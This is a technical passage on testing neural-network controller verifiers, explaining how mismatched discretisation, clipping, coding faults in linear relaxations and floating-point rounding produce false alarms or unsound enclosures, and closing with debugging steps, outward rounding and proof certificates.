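For TORA, a short calculation shows that the Euler version cannot meet its specification under any controller. With steps of half a second, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow

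next x₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂
next x₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.05 sin x₃,

where x₃ is the angle of the weight. Without the sine term, each step multiplies the distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin by √1.25, or 1.118. The sine term can reduce the new distance by at most 0.05. Every starting state is at least 0.864 from the origin, so from the second step on, the distance is always above 0.97. The furthest point of the goal is only 0.922 from the origin. At the start and after the first step, x₁ is below −0.7, while the goal requires at least −0.1.

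In the differential equation, the spring alone keeps this distance constant. The failures therefore come from the half-second Euler step, not the controllers.

The pendulum is a closer case. It starts at an angle of up to 1.175 radians, moving outward at up to 0.2 radians per second, and must be at or below 1 radian after half a second. From the highest starting angle and velocity, a constant acceleration of −2.2 radians per second squared would bring it to exactly 1 radian. Ten Euler steps with the same acceleration bring it only to 1.0275, because each step uses the velocity from the start of that step. The real acceleration isn't constant, but an error of this size could easily change whether the pendulum is found to meet the limit.

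immrax analyses yet another version of the pendulum, in which the network adjusts the control continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that this version fails too, and show a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set that misses the safe range.

### False alarms

Such differences can also put a simulated state outside a correct enclosure. In the earlier example, the state decays at a rate equal to its own value. If the verifier uses Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, so the exact half-width after ten steps from [−1, 1] is 0.349. If the engineer simulates the differential equation instead, a trajectory that starts at 1 ends at 0.368, and about 5% of trajectories from random starts end outside the enclosure.

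Running the simulation with the verifier's Euler steps removes these violations. The engineer can also halve the verifier's step, which extends the enclosure to 0.358 and shrinks the gap from 0.019 to 0.009. A gap that halves with the step probably comes from Euler error, while a coding fault usually leaves the gap about the same size.

A simulated trajectory can also leave a correct enclosure because the simulation updates the control at the wrong interval. In the continuous version of the state-halving system, holding the control constant for one second takes the state from 1 to 0.5. A simulation that runs the network continuously takes it only to 0.607, which is outside the exact enclosure. Counting the simulation's calls to the network reveals this mistake, since ten seconds with a one-second interval should give ten calls.

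A false alarm can occur if only one of the two programs clips the network's output to the motor limit. If the cart is at rest and the network returns −1.4, the next velocity is −1.4 without the limit and −1 with it, so a tight enclosure of either value excludes the other.

Many controllers also need the network's output converted into the control. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues subtract 20 from each output, and for one TORA controller they multiply the output by 22 and subtract 11. The engineer can find a missing conversion by printing the network's input, its output and the applied control for one state in both programs.

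A converted controller may still differ slightly from the original. When Akinwande and colleagues converted controllers to immrax's format, they checked that the outputs agreed to within 10⁻⁴. A difference of that size, multiplied by 22, would be 0.0022.

If a run's disturbance reached 0.12 and the verifier assumed at most 0.1, a state outside the enclosure doesn't show that the enclosure is incorrect. The simulation should therefore record the largest disturbance it used. It should also record the step number of each state, because comparing a state with the wrong step's enclosure also causes false alarms.

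If the violation disappears once both programs use the same model, the verifier did not cause it, but the proof may still be useless. The original simulation may have been closer to the real machine, or the outlying state may have been measured. In either case, the verifier analysed the wrong system, and the engineer has to change the verifier's model.

One option is to use a tool for continuous time. Another is to add a disturbance at least as large as the difference between an Euler step and the true motion. In the decay example, that difference is at most 0.0048 per step from any state in [−1, 1]. Allowing a disturbance of 0.005 at every step raises the half-width after ten steps from 0.349 to 0.381, which covers the true half-width of 0.368. The disturbance has to cover the difference for every state in the region, not only the simulated ones.

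### Coding faults

If both programs use the same model and a state still lies clearly outside the enclosure, the verifier has a fault. The programmer may have reversed the choice between upper and lower lines, which is an easy mistake in a method like that of Everett and colleagues.

In the state-halving system with λ = 0.5, the faulty program, which has the reversed choice, gives [−0.25, 0.25] after one step from [−1, 1], and half of all random runs end outside. With λ = 0, it gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is exactly right, while the correct program gives [−1, 1]. An engineer comparing the two programs on this system would prefer the faulty one. A network that computes u = +0.5x exposes the fault, because the faulty program with λ = 0 then returns [−1, 1], although the state can reach 1.5.

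Another fault is using a relaxation outside the region it was computed for. Take u = +0.5x again, with λ = 0 and a program that is otherwise correct. The first step from [−1, 1] gives the exact range, [−1.5, 1.5]. If the program reuses the lines for [−1, 1] in the second step, it gets an upper limit of 2.125, which is below the 2.25 that the state can reach.

Sensor noise can cause the same fault less visibly. If the state lies in [−1, 1] and the sensor can be off by 0.1, the network may receive an input of 1.1. Everett and colleagues therefore widen the network's input region by the noise. Without this, the upper line for a ReLU, computed on [−1, 1], gives 1.05 at an input of 1.1, which is below the neuron's actual output of 1.1.

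### Rounding and deployed arithmetic

Computers round most results to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Such errors are much smaller than the excess in most enclosures, but a loop that stretches distances magnifies them. Suppose each step adds an error of 10⁻⁷, a plausible size in 32-bit arithmetic. The inequality for accumulated excess then limits the total after 100 steps to 10⁻⁶ if L = 0.9, but allows it to reach 0.014 if L = 1.1.

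Rounding can make the verifier's bound wrong. It can also make the deployed network behave differently from the one the verifier analysed. Two 2021 attacks on verified networks exploited these weaknesses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that Zombori and colleagues used numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation software. Jia and Rinard's attack worked only if the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions.

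Szász and colleagues then showed that a verifier's bounds can be correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong for the same network when it runs on a computer. They modified a handwritten-digit classifier so that it classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one number format and 0.11% in another. The behaviour of three other networks depended on the order in which the computer added numbers.

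They tested ten verifier configurations on 100 images. For the network that depended on the number format, all ten wrongly verified at least one image. All ten also failed on the hardest of the three order-dependent networks, six failed on the middle one, and none failed on the easiest. Of the eight configurations that gave a result for Zombori and colleagues' older network, three failed.

These networks are image classifiers that someone deliberately built to deceive. Szász and colleagues tried eight computing environments, and the hardest network's hidden behaviour did not appear in any of them. An engineer who trained a controller in-house therefore has less reason to worry than one who downloaded it. But the experiment shows that a valid proof about the exact network may not cover the deployed one.

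### Wrong verdicts on record

Verifiers have also given wrong verdicts when nobody was trying to deceive them. In VNN-COMP 2023, the tool Marabou reported verifying an entire benchmark of vision transformers, which are networks that process images. According to Zhou and colleagues, the result was later found to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver. Comparing the competitors' verdicts could not expose the error, because no participant had found a counterexample to any of the properties.

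The three verifiers that failed on Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples were Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026, so a strong competition record does not rule out faults. The α,β-CROWN developers seem to take the problem seriously, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* credits them with proposing SoundnessBench for the competition. ACT, another 2026 entrant, automatically detects such faults by comparing sampled executions with its computed bounds.

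All of these cases concern networks alone, so they would not reveal faults in how a verifier handles physics, disturbances or the transfer of sets between steps.

### A sequence of tests

When a simulated state lies outside the enclosure, the engineer should first repeat the run that produced it, with the same starting state and disturbances but higher precision, for example 50 digits instead of 16. If the physics is continuous, the simulation also needs smaller time steps. A state that was outside only because of numerical error will then move inside or onto the edge, but if the enclosure is incorrect, the state will stay outside by about the same distance.

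The next test checks only the first step. This step starts from the given set, so it has no excess from earlier steps, and with few coordinates a fine grid covers the set well. If the first step passes and a later one fails, the fault may be in what the program carries from one step to the next, such as the reused lines above.

The engineer can then shrink the starting set to the single state that led to the violation and fix the disturbances at their recorded values. The enclosure should shrink to the simulated trajectory, apart from rounding and, in continuous time, a small error margin. If it ends up somewhere else, the verifier and the simulator are using different weights, scaling or physics. If it matches, the fault is probably in how the verifier handles sets.

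Widening the starting set again can help locate the error more precisely. In the example with reversed lines, the violation returns only when the interval crosses zero, which suggests that the error involves the neurons that can be either on or off.

The next test is to split the starting set. A loose but sound enclosure should then tighten towards the samples without ever excluding one. An incorrect enclosure may keep excluding a sample, or may grow to include one it had excluded. The table compares a correct but loose program with the faulty one on the state-halving system, whose true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5].

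| Test | Correct program, λ = 0 | Reversed lines, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from [−1, 1] | [−1, 1], all runs inside | [−0.25, 0.25], half the runs outside |
| Starting set shrunk to 0.9 | 0.45, as simulated | 0.45, as simulated |
| Starting set split at zero | [−0.5, 0.5], smaller than before | [−0.5, 0.5], larger than before |

After the split, both programs return the exact range, which contains every sample. The faulty program is still unsound, because its first enclosure excluded reachable states. An enclosure that grows after splitting suggests a fault but does not prove one, since a sound program may use new slopes for each cell and get slightly wider bounds in places.

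The last test is to compare the result with that of a second tool, preferably one that shares no code with the first. CLIPPER and CROWN-Reach both use the auto_LiRPA library to bound the network, so a bug there could affect both.

If two enclosures for the same step of the same system do not overlap, at least one is incorrect. If one contains the other, the smaller may be correct and tighter, or it may be incorrect. Separate bounds on the state-halving system give [−1.5, 1.5], which contains both one-step results in the table, so comparing the results with this interval does not distinguish the programs. An inner approximation is more useful here because any enclosure that fails to contain it must be incorrect.

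A disagreement between tools can also come from a clerical error. In Sasaki and colleagues' report, a table lists immrax as having falsified the attitude control specification, but the text says immrax verified it. An engineer should check each tool's original output before looking for a bug.

Once a test reproduces the fault, a smaller network makes the cause easier to find. Zhou and colleagues describe DelBugV, a tool that shrinks a network while keeping the error, although it needs a failing case to start from.

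### Guarantees beyond testing

Outward rounding protects a bound against the verifier's rounding errors. Whenever a result has more digits than the computer can store, the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. With three decimals, the bounds on 2/3 would be 0.666 and 0.667. In 64-bit arithmetic, this widens a bound by only about one part in 10¹⁶ per operation. The bigger drawbacks are extra programming work and slower computation, because every operation has to follow the rule, including those in matrix libraries that normally round to the nearest value.

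Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding gives valid bounds on the exact network. The bounds also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format and adds numbers in the same order. If the hardware can change the order, this second guarantee does not hold, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A controller that always runs its operations in one known order is therefore easier to certify than one on parallel hardware. They mention as another option fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

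A proof certificate lets a separate program check a verdict without trusting the verifier. In the state-halving system, let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), so the next state is x − 0.5a + 0.5b. With λ = 0.5, the verifier can hand over three inequalities that hold on [−1, 1]:

a ≥ 0.5x, b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5, x ≤ 1.

Multiplying each by 0.5 and combining them gives

next state ≤ x − 0.25x − 0.25x + 0.25 = 0.5x + 0.25 ≤ 0.75.

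The checker only has to confirm the inequalities and repeat this arithmetic, which it can do with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the lines, so the checker can be much simpler than the verifier.

The number of certificates can become very large. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts. Certifying that proof would require at least 1.2 million bounds (1,024 parts × 50 control steps × 12 coordinates × 2 limits), each relying on lines for up to 192 neurons. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers work only with a particular underlying verifier, so they cannot check most other tools.

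In a formally verified implementation, the developers prove that the code returns sound bounds for every input, so individual runs need no certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one such program, a robustness certifier for networks alone. Writing such a proof takes far more work than testing, and a change to the code, such as a faster relaxation, requires a new proof. The proof also depends on its assumptions, so if it treats all numbers as exact, rounding can still make a bound wrong.
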